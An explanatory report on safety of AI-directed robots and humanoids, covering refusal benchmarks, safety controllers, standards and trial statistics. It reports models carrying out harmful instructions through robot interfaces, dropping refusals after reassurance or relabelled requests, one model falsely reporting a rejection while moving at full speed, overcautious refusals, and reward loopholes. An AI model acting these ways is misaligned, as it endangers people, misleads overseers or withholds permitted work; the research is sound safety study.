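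ASIMOV's question-and-answer tests can't detect this problem, because they only require the model to give a verdict. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) introduced the RoboHarm benchmark, which gives seven models the same harmful instructions through different interfaces and includes 864 trials on a real two-armed robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* reports the RoboHarm results for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60%. It stabbed a baby doll in 17 of 20 attempts.

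*Inspect Robots* (2026) took four of its instructions from RoboHarm and used the same type of robot, but got a different result. Astra and three other models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. Differences in the software around the model may explain why the results differ, since RoboHarm was designed to show that the interface affects refusals. If so, a refusal rate applies to a model and its control software together, and a maker who changes the software has to test again.

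The gap between what a model says and what it does also varies by model. Across 11,480 test episodes, *SayDo* (2026) found that three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, carried out hazardous instructions far more often when controlling a robot than they endorsed them in conversation. They usually flagged the hazard before acting. Three closed models didn't show this gap, though they had other weaknesses.

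Some policies can't refuse an instruction because they output only movements. Developers can add a guard, a program that screens each instruction before it reaches the policy. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, up to 95% of harmful runs ended with the task completed and no flag raised. The guards mostly caught openly harmful requests and missed requests for ordinary acts with a harmful purpose.

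Harm can also come from the way a robot carries out a task. *LEASH* (2026) shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water and GPT-6 Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. The paper adds three checks around the model, all using the same safety policy. It reports that four of six models then caused no harm on a physical robot, though there were only 13 physical tasks.

In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, tests whether the model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, flags impossible tasks and asks a person for help. *ARC* (2026) argues that this test doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site, which the operating conditions have to specify.

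### Testing a model that directs a humanoid

Bajrami and colleagues tested whether language models obey limits that already have numbers. In their system, a model hears a person's command, reads the sensors and calls one of the humanoid's skills, such as walking forward at a chosen speed. Five rules override anything the operator says:

- stop if the camera disconnects;
- move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person is within a metre;
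- halt when a person is within half a metre;
- sit down when the battery falls below 15%;
- stay inside the workspace.

The benchmark has three levels: typed commands with invented sensor readings, a physics simulation, and a real Unitree G1 humanoid. So far only the text level is complete. The simulation results are preliminary, and the physical evidence is a single check in which the robot stayed still after the camera was unplugged.

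Each decision falls into one of four categories. Suppose a person stands 0.9 metres away and the operator orders the robot forward at 60% speed. Walking at 30% is correct compliance, refusing to move is overcompliance, walking at 50% is undercompliance, and walking at 60% is a full violation. The table counts undercompliance and full violations at the text level, over five sessions of 100 commands each. When the history was shortened, the model received only the last 20 messages in full, plus a summary of the rest.

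| Model | Violations, full history | Violations, shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| qwen3:8b, run locally | 156 | 51 |

These are small or older models, and current ones may do better, but the types of failure are still informative. GPT-4o-mini once reported rejecting a command while ordering the movement at the full requested speed. Gemini had the best record but was often too cautious. Each session included 17 cases where it could have slowed down instead of refusing, and with the full history it did so in fewer than two on average.

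Bajrami and colleagues conclude that limits with clear thresholds should be enforced by a monitor, a small program that compares a sensor reading with the threshold and acts on the result. The cloud models were too slow for this, with median response times between 3.7 and 5.9 seconds when the camera rule allowed half a second. A monitor is also needed to interrupt the model, since Gemini once called the stop function hundreds of times without replying to the operator. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likewise says its models' ability to stop when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

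This argument is convincing for rules about distances and battery levels. The language model would still have to handle the rules that depend on context, which the benchmark hasn't tested yet. If a model does poorly on the easy rules, that is a reason to doubt its judgement about knives and bleach, but doing well on them wouldn't establish that it can be trusted with the harder ones.

### When a robot meets the wrong criterion

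In the simulated version of the same test, a larger model called qwen3:30b avoided all violations by refusing 62% of the commands. An engineer who chose models by their violation count would have picked one that refuses most commands. The count is a bad measure because it rewards this behaviour. The model had not learned to exploit it, since nobody had trained the model to lower the count. Bajrami and colleagues instead propose measuring the share of decisions that comply correctly, which penalises needless refusals as much as violations.

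In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, one robot policy also got a misleadingly good safety result. It failed every request that included a reason, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. This made it seem safer than other policies when people gave harmful reasons for their requests. The researchers could tell because they had also tried harmless reasons.

Using a bad criterion to train a model is riskier than using it to choose between models, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. If engineers reward a kitchen robot when no dirty dishes appear in its camera view, it can earn the reward by washing the dishes, hiding them in a cupboard or pointing the camera elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues describe a hypothetical cleaning robot that sweeps trash under the rug.

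Jindal and colleagues used a reward with this kind of obvious loophole. To teach a model to respect the limits of a robot's body, they penalised it for pointing at any forbidden object, which it could avoid by pointing at nothing. They therefore also checked its general pointing accuracy, which didn't change significantly, while its violations fell below those of every major model they had tested. In the kitchen example, the equivalent check would be for a person to open the cupboards now and then.

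### Who may give the orders

Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings but doesn't specify which ones. In a home, the owner, a child, a visitor and the cleaning company that uses the robot may want different things. According to Liu and colleagues, the governance of a humanoid has to cover, among other things, "under whose authority" it acts.

It makes sense to give people different powers instead of ranking them from top to bottom. Anyone near the robot should be able to make it stop or keep its distance. Only the owner or employer should assign work, and only whoever is responsible for the site should loosen a safety limit. A child could then stop the robot but not have it turn on the stove, and a visitor could keep it away from her bag but not send it to another room. If the cleaning company orders the robot into a bedroom and the resident objects, the robot should stay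 out, because the company can sort out its contract later but the resident can't undo the intrusion.

This arrangement has drawbacks. A prankster could keep stopping a robot in a shop, and "stop" can't just mean "freeze" if the robot is holding a hot pan. An employer might also pressure workers not to stop the robot.

Robots can't easily verify what people tell them. A child, for example, can claim that a parent has given permission. In *SayDo*, a single reassurance overturned the refusals of some closed models, and pushback overturned refusals about twice as often in the robot simulator as in chat. Sermanet and colleagues point out that no constitution can protect a robot that knows its surroundings only through text, because someone can call a bomb a cake and tell the robot to deliver it. A robot should therefore require something other than conversation before loosening a limit, such as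 a login or a physical key.

### Written rules or learned judgement

People can read written rules, argue about them and change them for a particular site. After an accident, an investigator can find the rule that failed. Sermanet and colleagues add that a shared constitution gives different models a common standard, which matters because small, fast models may know less about safety. Rules can also work well in tests. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), a planner based on explicit rules blocked every attack in a 70-case benchmark and completed all the legitimate tasks, while a language model acting as a judge let about 3% of attacks through and completed 86% of the legitimate tasks. The planner also carried out 40 safe instructions without refusing any.

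Rules can give absurd results in situations their authors didn't foresee. In a live trial of the ASIMOV system, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would severely limit a household robot. Adding exceptions makes the list of rules longer and harder to review.

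Supporters of learned judgement can reply that a capable model has already learned not to mix bleach with ammonia, and thousands of other things nobody would think to write down. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's judgements 83.6% of the time without any constitution. The robot experiments are the best counterargument, because a model's knowledge is of little use if it flags a hazard and then goes ahead, or if someone can persuade it to drop its objection. Learned judgement is also hard to inspect before an accident.

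Sermanet and colleagues think that robots need both rules and common sense, with common sense guiding how the model interprets the rules. But if the model's judgement can override a prohibition, a user can get past it by persuading the model. It is safer to let judgement add caution but not remove a written limit, and to count needless refusals so that the extra caution doesn't make the robot useless. In the kitchen, a written rule would forbid combining any cleaning products, and the model would use its judgement to recognise one in an unlabelled bottle. The rule would also forbid some harmless combinations, but most owners would probably accept that.

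## How is a walking robot kept from hurting people when something fails?

The usual protection against mechanical faults, such as a knee giving way, is the emergency stop, a red button that cuts power to a machine's motors. When someone presses it on a fixed factory arm, brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished.

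If Agility's 129-kilogram Digit 5 toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 26 kilometres an hour. The fall would release as much energy as dropping the robot's heaviest load, 22.7 kilograms, from a height of five metres. A fall starting from a five-degree lean would take little more than a second. These figures are only a rough guide because a real robot bends as it falls, but a person standing within two metres would have very little time to move.

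### Ways to stop without falling

A machine's safe state is the condition it must reach after a fault so that it harms nobody. A factory arm is usually safe once its power is off, but a walking robot must first get into a position it can hold without power, which requires time, working motors and a working balance controller.

Digit's Category 1 stop delays the power cut until the robot has slowed down. A legged robot will fall without power even when it is standing still, so it also has to finish its step, put both feet on the floor and lower its body before the power goes off.

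Crouching or sitting makes any fall shorter. If Digit 5 halved its height before toppling, the fall would release half as much energy and the head would land about 30% more slowly. If the robot needs half a second to detect a person and another second and a half to sit, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres before it is seated. The robot might still topple towards them while sitting down, so it should start to react when they are about five metres away.

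A robot that steps aside to avoid a worker can carry on working, but it may step into someone else. Stepping aside also requires working legs. The German company Neura Robotics says it designed its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, to cope when a joint stops responding. According to founder David Reger, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. If this works, the robot lands roughly where it stood and not on someone two metres away. Reger's account, in Mint, includes no test results.

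Designers can also make a fall less harmful. A 30-kilogram robot as tall as Digit 5 would land with less than a quarter of Digit 5's energy, though it probably couldn't lift the same containers. Soft covers and joints that give way can spread the force of a blow. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent research emphasises such yielding mechanisms, along with control methods that handle broken hardware and falls. The Californian company Dexmate avoids legs and puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the robot's centre of mass low. However, some wheeled robots also need power to balance.

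The right way for a robot to stop depends on what it is doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that engineers must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when its authorization to act is withdrawn. For example, a humanoid holding a full container above its head should lower the container before sitting.

### Working out which risks remain

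Safety engineers assessing a robot under ISO 12100 estimate the severity and likelihood of each hazard twice, before and after choosing a protective measure. They should first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards and automatic safety functions, and use warnings and training for whatever risk is left. The table gives an invented example for a humanoid that loads containers.

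| Hazard | First estimate | Protective measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls on a passer-by | Serious injury; likely over several years if people pass all day | A barrier around the work cell | A technician enters to clear a jam |
| An arm traps a hand against a shelf | Serious injury; less likely | Limits on the arm's force and speed | Bruises |
| A container slips from the grip | Broken foot; fairly likely | Low carrying height; a gripper that stays closed without power | A damaged container breaks open |

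The second estimate is necessary because a protective measure can create a new hazard. Agility's external safety controller, for example, created one because Digit could fall if it lost contact with the controller. Somebody also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since that can't be calculated.

Wheeled warehouse robots mostly keep people safe by stopping when an object gets too close. According to Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise pointed out at a trade show that this method doesn't suit humanoids, whose main value is that they touch things. A humanoid's safety system has to allow contact with a container but prevent contact with the hand of a worker on the other side. Wise counted seven problems to solve before humanoids could leave the work cell, including detecting people, controlling the load and making safe hands or grippers.

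### Performance levels

Some protective measures are safety functions, such as stopping the robot when someone opens a gate. The standard ISO 13849 defines five performance levels for the reliability of these functions. Each level has a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would keep the function from working when needed. Engineers choose the required level by judging how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way.

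| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Typical reason to require it |
|---|---|---|
| a | One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | Three in a million to one in 100,000 | Slight injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance to avoid it |
| c | One to three in a million | Slight injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid; or serious injury, rare exposure and avoidable |
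| d | One in ten million to one in a million | Serious injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance to avoid it |
| e | One in 100 million to one in ten million | Serious injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid |

In 2025, Automation World reported that Digit's safety computer provided functions at level d. The Digit it described worked behind barriers. Without barriers, people would be near the robot all day and have about a second to get clear if it fell, so an assessor might require level e for some functions.

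Even level d allows some failures in a large fleet. If the 1,000 robots in Agility's biggest contract each worked 600 hours a month, they would run for 7.2 million hours a year. Across the fleet, a single level-d function would fail dangerously about one to seven times a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody if self-tests or technicians found the fault before anyone depended on the function.

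A learned policy can't easily earn a performance level, the safety rating that engineers calculate from the known failure rates of parts, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that self-tests catch. Engineers also strictly control how programmers write and change the software. But a policy can swing an arm into a worker while every part is working, because the camera image was unlike anything in training. There is no published failure rate for that kind of error, and the rate would change with the site and each round of training. Duplicating the policy doesn't help if both copies make the same mistake.

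A humanoid's neural network is hard to rate mainly because nobody can check every image it might receive, and measuring its failure rate in operation would take millions of hours. Mint's report contrasts "deterministic" conventional robots with humanoids whose AI is "probabilistic", but a network that always gave the same output for the same image would still be hard to rate.

### What a separate safety controller can and can't solve

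Makers can leave the policy unrated and rate only the safety functions that can overrule it. Assessors then don't have to predict what the policy will do. They examine the chain from the sensor through the controller to the motors, and add up the rates of dangerous failure. For example, if in ten million hours the sensor fails dangerously three times, the controller once and the motor cut-off twice, the whole function fails dangerously six times, which is still within level d.

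The last step in this chain is harder for a walking robot than for a factory arm. An arm's safety function can end with a switch that cuts the power, so even a power failure leads to the safe state. A humanoid has to sit down under control, which requires a charged battery, working leg motors and a working balance controller. If a robot relied on a learned balance controller like Figure's to sit down safely, its safety function would include a learned part.

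Person-detection systems are also difficult to safety-rate. A safety-rated laser scanner can stop a machine whenever anything comes within two metres, but a humanoid that did this could never approach a shelf. It has to distinguish people from shelves, and learned vision is the most practical way to do so. Suppose a detector recognises 9,999 out of 10,000 people who approach, and ten people approach every hour. It would miss someone about once in 1,000 hours, a thousand times as often as level d allows. Taking more pictures of each person would help only if the detector made different mistakes in different pictures.

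### How Digit 5 handles people nearby

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a "cooperatively safe" robot, meaning it can share a space with people but not handle the same object as them at the same time. Wise reserves the word "collaborative" for a robot that can do both. Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers around its robots. Chief business officer Daniel Diez says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls.

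When Digit 5 detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or stays still to let them pass, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. If the person comes very close, it can fold its legs and sit. It also signals its movements with lights and sounds. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says the response depends on exactly what kind of human presence the robot detects. Agility doesn't want the robot to switch off and need a restart every time someone walks past. These accounts don't cover what Digit 5 does if a leg motor fails while a person is nearby.

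The safety controller triggers these responses. Agility Robotics had already moved it onto the robot in earlier Digits, so it could step in if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. The robot now comes to a controlled stop if communication with it is lost. Agility has also partnered with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a FORT pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once, and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide.

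Digit 5 uses an NVIDIA computer called IGX Thor to detect people. Part of the computer's chip, which NVIDIA calls a safety island, has its own power, clocks and connections, so a fault in the main processor shouldn't affect it. NVIDIA describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, an IEC 61508 rating with the same range of failure rates as performance level e. The rating applies to the hardware and doesn't measure how often the neural network will overlook a person.

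NVIDIA's design for safety cameras mounted around a workplace includes a program that checks for blocked lenses, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it finds a problem, the system stops relying on the cameras and uses the robot's onboard protection instead. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer. While the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system switches off some of the forklift's own safety functions so that it can work faster, and switches them back on when a worker enters. The certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected this concept, but a forklift can stop without falling, whereas a walking robot might not. The monitoring program might also detect dimmed lights but miss a worker crouching behind a shelf in good light.

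Agility accepts that makers must measure how well AI safety functions perform, including how well they detect their own failures, and keep checking them after deployment. It mentions unanticipated conditions and gradual changes in a model's performance. Its public accounts of Digit 5 don't include figures for how often the robot fails to detect a person.

### What outsiders have checked

The approval that Digit received from an OSHA-recognised laboratory almost certainly doesn't cover Digit 5. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, published in November 2025, reports that Digit passed a field inspection at an online retailer's warehouse, but doesn't name the laboratory or the version of the robot. Around the same time, the newsletter writer Torres reported that the company's deployments used the fourth generation of Digit.

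These inspections check for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards on site. Agility acknowledges that they are site-specific, but also says that passing one "proves that Digit is ready for real-world applications". That claim is too strong, because every humanoid Agility had deployed in the field worked behind barriers. Passing can support the claim that the inspected robot is safe in that warehouse, but it is little evidence that a new robot can safely share an aisle with people.

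Digit 5's certification has several steps left. Quartz (2026) reported in June that NVIDIA and Agility planned to have NVIDIA's inspection laboratory check Digit's safety software, AI components and protection against hacking. An outside body would then carry out the final certification. NVIDIA's laboratory is independently accredited, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in robots that use its computers, so the outside body's decision matters more. Agility also expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark, which it needs for sale in the European Union.

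Agility's executives have given different accounts of its progress. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, chief executive Peggy Johnson called cooperative safety a hard problem and claimed, "we have solved it". In September 2026, Velagapudi said Agility was still building a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. His account fits better with techAU's report that the robot has yet to complete certification.

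### Standards for robots that can fall

No published international standard yet fully covers a walking robot's balance. The table lists the main documents and how far each had progressed, according to the latest reports from 2025 and 2026.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their work cells | Revised edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance | Committee draft; publication expected by mid-2028 |
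| ANSI/A3 TR R15.108 | The same type of robot, in a North American technical report | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions | In development |
| ISO 13482, revised | Personal care robots, including those in homes | Moving into final approval in May 2026 |

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. It makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds cybersecurity and brings in the rules for robots that work directly with people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). In a comment below the article, a reader, Akshay Chalana, quotes the new definition of an industrial robot and argues that it can include humanoids, but that the standard doesn't cover the hazards created when they move around. This isn't an official interpretation, but a study group at IEEE, the international engineering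 association, also found gaps in the existing rules.

More than 60 people took part in that group, which published its findings in September 2025. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the group recommended work on classifying humanoids, measuring their stability and making their interaction with people safe. The group's leader, Aaron Prather, calls stability the top safety concern in his slides. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he proposes that some organisations develop measurements of stability while others write rules for how a robot should behave when it starts to fall. Both are necessary because a robot that recovers from a standard push in a laboratory may still fall towards a person when its knee fails.

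ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill the gap in industry. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a shop or home. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. The standard might therefore not cover a humanoid that a remote operator steers at all times, even though it would be just as heavy if it fell. ISO plans a separate second part on fitting these robots into a particular workplace.

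Work on the draft began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says the aim is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for new designs but makes good tests important, because an assessor can't simply check for a particular part. In September 2026 the draft was still in committee, and ISO's member countries had yet to vote on it.

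Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, before the expected publication of ISO 25785-1. Oitzman argued in 2025 that companies couldn't safely deploy humanoids collaboratively around people until the new standards were ready. The standards are voluntary, so they don't prevent an earlier launch, although the law may impose separate duties. The first customers and certifiers will have to judge Digit 5 using older standards and a draft that could still change.

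The revision of ISO 13482 matters more for humanoids in homes. It covers how makers identify hazards, assess risks and consider different uses, but it doesn't set limits, propose test methods or provide for enforcement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). In the interview, the South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee says this leaves a gap because people and robots change each other's behaviour. For example, a resident might step back from the robot and trip, even though it didn't touch them or move too fast.

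Lee also argues that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, have too little say in the working groups. Their speed and balance affect how much warning they need. Lack of enforcement is a weak criticism of a standard, because governments normally handle enforcement. The lack of limits and tests is more serious, because two makers could assess the risk of a fall and reach different conclusions about what is safe, with no common test to compare them.

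### Incidents and the Figure lawsuit

Few cases of humanoids hurting people are publicly known. Mint's report describes two mishaps that spread widely online. One humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers said in mid-2026 that they knew of no one killed or seriously injured by a humanoid. This is only slightly reassuring, because only a few thousand humanoids were doing any work, and those in factories often had barriers around them. Both mishaps happened around the public, which the new industrial standard does not cover.

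The most serious allegations about a particular company come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in federal court in California. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports his claim that Figure dismissed him after he complained about safety. Gruendel alleges that he told chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors.

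Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance, calls his allegations false and says it will discredit them in court. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. Thubron's article covers the start of the case and reports no ruling, so it doesn't show whether the allegations are true or where the case stands at the end of 2026.

If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel alleges, the robot did the damage with its strength, not by falling. Having the robot sit down when someone approaches wouldn't protect that person from an arm that is already moving. To prevent such injuries, engineers have to limit the arm's force and speed whatever the policy commands, or build a weaker robot. Brad Porter, founder of the robot maker Cobot, has chosen to build weaker robots. They have wheels, move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. They are strong enough to push hospital carts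 but not to lift every container in a warehouse.

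## How many trials show that a robot is reliable enough?

A humanoid that sits down safely when somebody approaches may fail to do so the next time, so one demonstration proves little. Testers have to repeat the trial, and how many times depends on the claim they are testing. Twenty trials will usually expose a robot that drops one container in three. Showing that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours of operation without such an injury, so a maker also needs other kinds of evidence for that claim.

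### How a tester runs a trial

To measure how reliably a humanoid moves containers from a shelf to a conveyor, a tester decides which containers to use, how full to make them and where to put them. She writes down what counts as success, starts the robot and keeps a hand near the stop button. Afterwards she scores the attempt, records any help the robot needed and puts everything back for the next one. At each step she can make the robot look more reliable than it is, often without meaning to.

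The wording of the success criterion can determine whether a trial counts as a success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated while putting down the cup and tipped it over. Two of the three researchers watching counted this as a failure, and the third counted it as a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion and someone else score the trials, which makes gaps in the wording easier to notice.

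Starting conditions can matter even more. In the same paper, two policies each attempted to fold a T-shirt five times from each of five starting arrangements, and succeeded in 72% and 80% of attempts. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements. Testing only those three would have given a success rate of 100% for both policies, while testing only the other two would have given 30% and 50%. After the laboratory was reorganised, the first policy failed all eight attempts from arrangements where it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20.

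To keep comparisons fair, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching each scene to a stored image and alternating between policies without telling the scorer which one is running. The scorer also shouldn't be someone who recorded the demonstrations, because those people know how to arrange the scene to help the robot do well.

A generous time limit also raises a robot's success rate. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study, found that robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, even though the simulated task should have been easier. An operator decided when to give up on a real attempt, while the simulator stopped after a fixed time. When the team cut off the real attempts at the same point, the real success rate was similarly low.

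Gao and colleagues want records to separate success at the first attempt, success after a retry and success with a person's help. Suppose a robot places 80 of 100 containers at the first attempt, 12 more after trying again and another six after the tester nudges them. Its maker could advertise a success rate of 80%, 92% or 98% from the same real results, depending on which successes it counted.

Partial credit can also mislead. *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on full-sized Tian Gong humanoids, with ten trials per policy and task and points for reaching milestones. The best policy scored 66.7% at putting scattered clothes into a washing machine. A score like that could mean the robot finished the job two times out of three, or that it got two thirds of the way every time and never finished.

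### Sorting failures by severity

Gu and colleagues stopped testing any version of their policy that moved unsafely and reported it as "Unsafe" instead of scoring it. This is better than averaging a dangerous movement into the result, but the label doesn't distinguish a bumped table from a near fall onto a person. A tester can record that difference with a few severity classes, such as these invented ones for the container job.

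| Class | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | The container sits crooked on the belt | Scores a failure and continues |
| Damage | A dropped container breaks open | Records the loss and checks the grip |
| Possible minor injury | An arm pushes the tester's hand | Ends the session and reviews the force limits |
| Possible serious injury | The robot topples towards the tester | Stops all trials until engineers find the cause |

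The last two classes should include harm that the tester prevented. If she presses the stop button as an arm swings towards her head, the attempt belongs in the bottom row even though nobody was hurt. Each class also needs its own failure rate, because a robot that leaves five of 100 containers crooked is much safer than one that throws five.

### What 20 successes in a row show

Suppose the robot succeeds in all 20 trials. Its true success rate, the rate it would reach over endless trials in the same conditions, could still be well below 100%. A robot with a true rate of 83% would succeed in all 20 trials about one time in 40, so 83% is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time.

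Ten trials per task is the most common number in Abuelsamen's survey of robot-hand research, and it provides even less evidence of reliability. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for every possible result out of ten. Seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, and ten successes with any rate above 72%. Abuelsamen calculates that reducing the margin of error to ten percentage points either way takes about 100 trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 for the same reason.

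If a robot fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a robot that hasn't failed in *n* trials, setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

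For the first row, this rule gives a success rate of at least 86% rather than 83%, because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while the interval above allows 2.5% on each side. To show a success rate of at least 98%, a maker would need about 150 trials with no failures. If the robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, the tester could only be confident that its true success rate was above 93%.

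These figures assume the maker reports every test. Suppose it trains ten versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 70%, and gives each ten trials. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version will succeed nine or ten times, and the maker may choose that version for its announcement.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one because both results are uncertain. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. At a minute per trial, the 712 trials for both policies would take about 12 hours, not counting repairs.

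Testers can reduce the number of trials by running both policies from the same starting conditions and looking at the pairs where only one policy succeeds. Abuelsamen finds that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming the policies get different results in 30% of them, or about 17 pairs.

The TRI LBM Team ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy was running. It made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, so that differences between policies would show. It warns that absolute success rates depend on task difficulty. A buyer therefore can't conclude that a robot that succeeds 50% of the time in this study is worse than one that succeeds 98% of the time in a warehouse.

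### Stopping early

A tester can also save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. She can't do this by checking an ordinary confidence interval after every trial, because each check adds to the risk of being misled by chance. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) designed a sequential test that lets her check as often as she likes.

The test starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, one with the old policy and one with the new, it multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀). Here *r*₁ is the new policy's result and *r*₀ the old policy's, both between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight that the test adjusts using earlier results. The tester declares the new policy better if the score reaches 20. If the new policy isn't better, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

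When ξ is 0.5, a pair in which the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 raises the evidence by 20%, so 17 such pairs in a row would be enough to conclude that the new policy is better. If the tester recorded only passes and failures, and neither attempt counted as a pass, the same pair would leave the evidence unchanged.

Snyder and colleagues reanalysed the TRI LBM Team's trials for five tasks on real robots. The original fixed design used 500 trials. The best sequential test for pass/fail results would have used 376, and the new test with graded scores would have used 286. Four of the five comparisons were settled with graded scores, compared with two with pass/fail results. An existing sequential test would have used slightly fewer trials than the new one on the graded scores, 260, so the saving here comes more from the scoring than from the new test. However, graded scores favour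 the policy that gets further on average, which may not be the one that completes the task more often.

### Choosing the most useful conditions

Sequential tests determine when the tester can stop, but she still has to decide where to put the containers. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to choose. The model predicts the robot's score in each possible set of conditions and selects the next trial that is expected to improve its predictions most, for example where its prediction is least certain.

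The researchers first tested a robot arm on three tasks in 2,331 combinations of object position, table height and camera position. They then sampled from these results to simulate shorter test programmes. After 30 initial random trials, the model typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing, out of a budget of 100, to predict the arm's scores equally well.

Liao and colleagues varied only three conditions and assumed that the policy would behave the same way if they repeated a trial. They expect larger savings with more conditions, but haven't shown them. Because the model may select difficult or unusual conditions, the share of successes among the selected trials can't be used to estimate the overall success rate. The tester has to estimate it from the model's predictions instead.

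### Why 65,000 hours say little about rare injuries

The 3/*n* rule applies to hours as well as trials. Agility has reported more than 65,000 operating hours for Digit, and makers said in mid-2026 that they knew of nobody killed or seriously injured by a humanoid. That statement isn't an injury record, because it doesn't give the hours it covers and leaves out minor injuries and near misses. The calculation that follows is therefore an illustration, not a finding about Digit.

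If 65,000 hours had passed without a serious injury, the rate would probably be below one in 21,700 hours. For a fleet of 1,000 robots each working 600 hours a month, that could still mean as many as 330 or so serious injuries a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million hours would take about three million hours without a serious injury. Ten robots working around the clock would need 34 years to reach that total. The large fleet would need only five months, but it would be working among people it might injure while the evidence was collected. One serious injury during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

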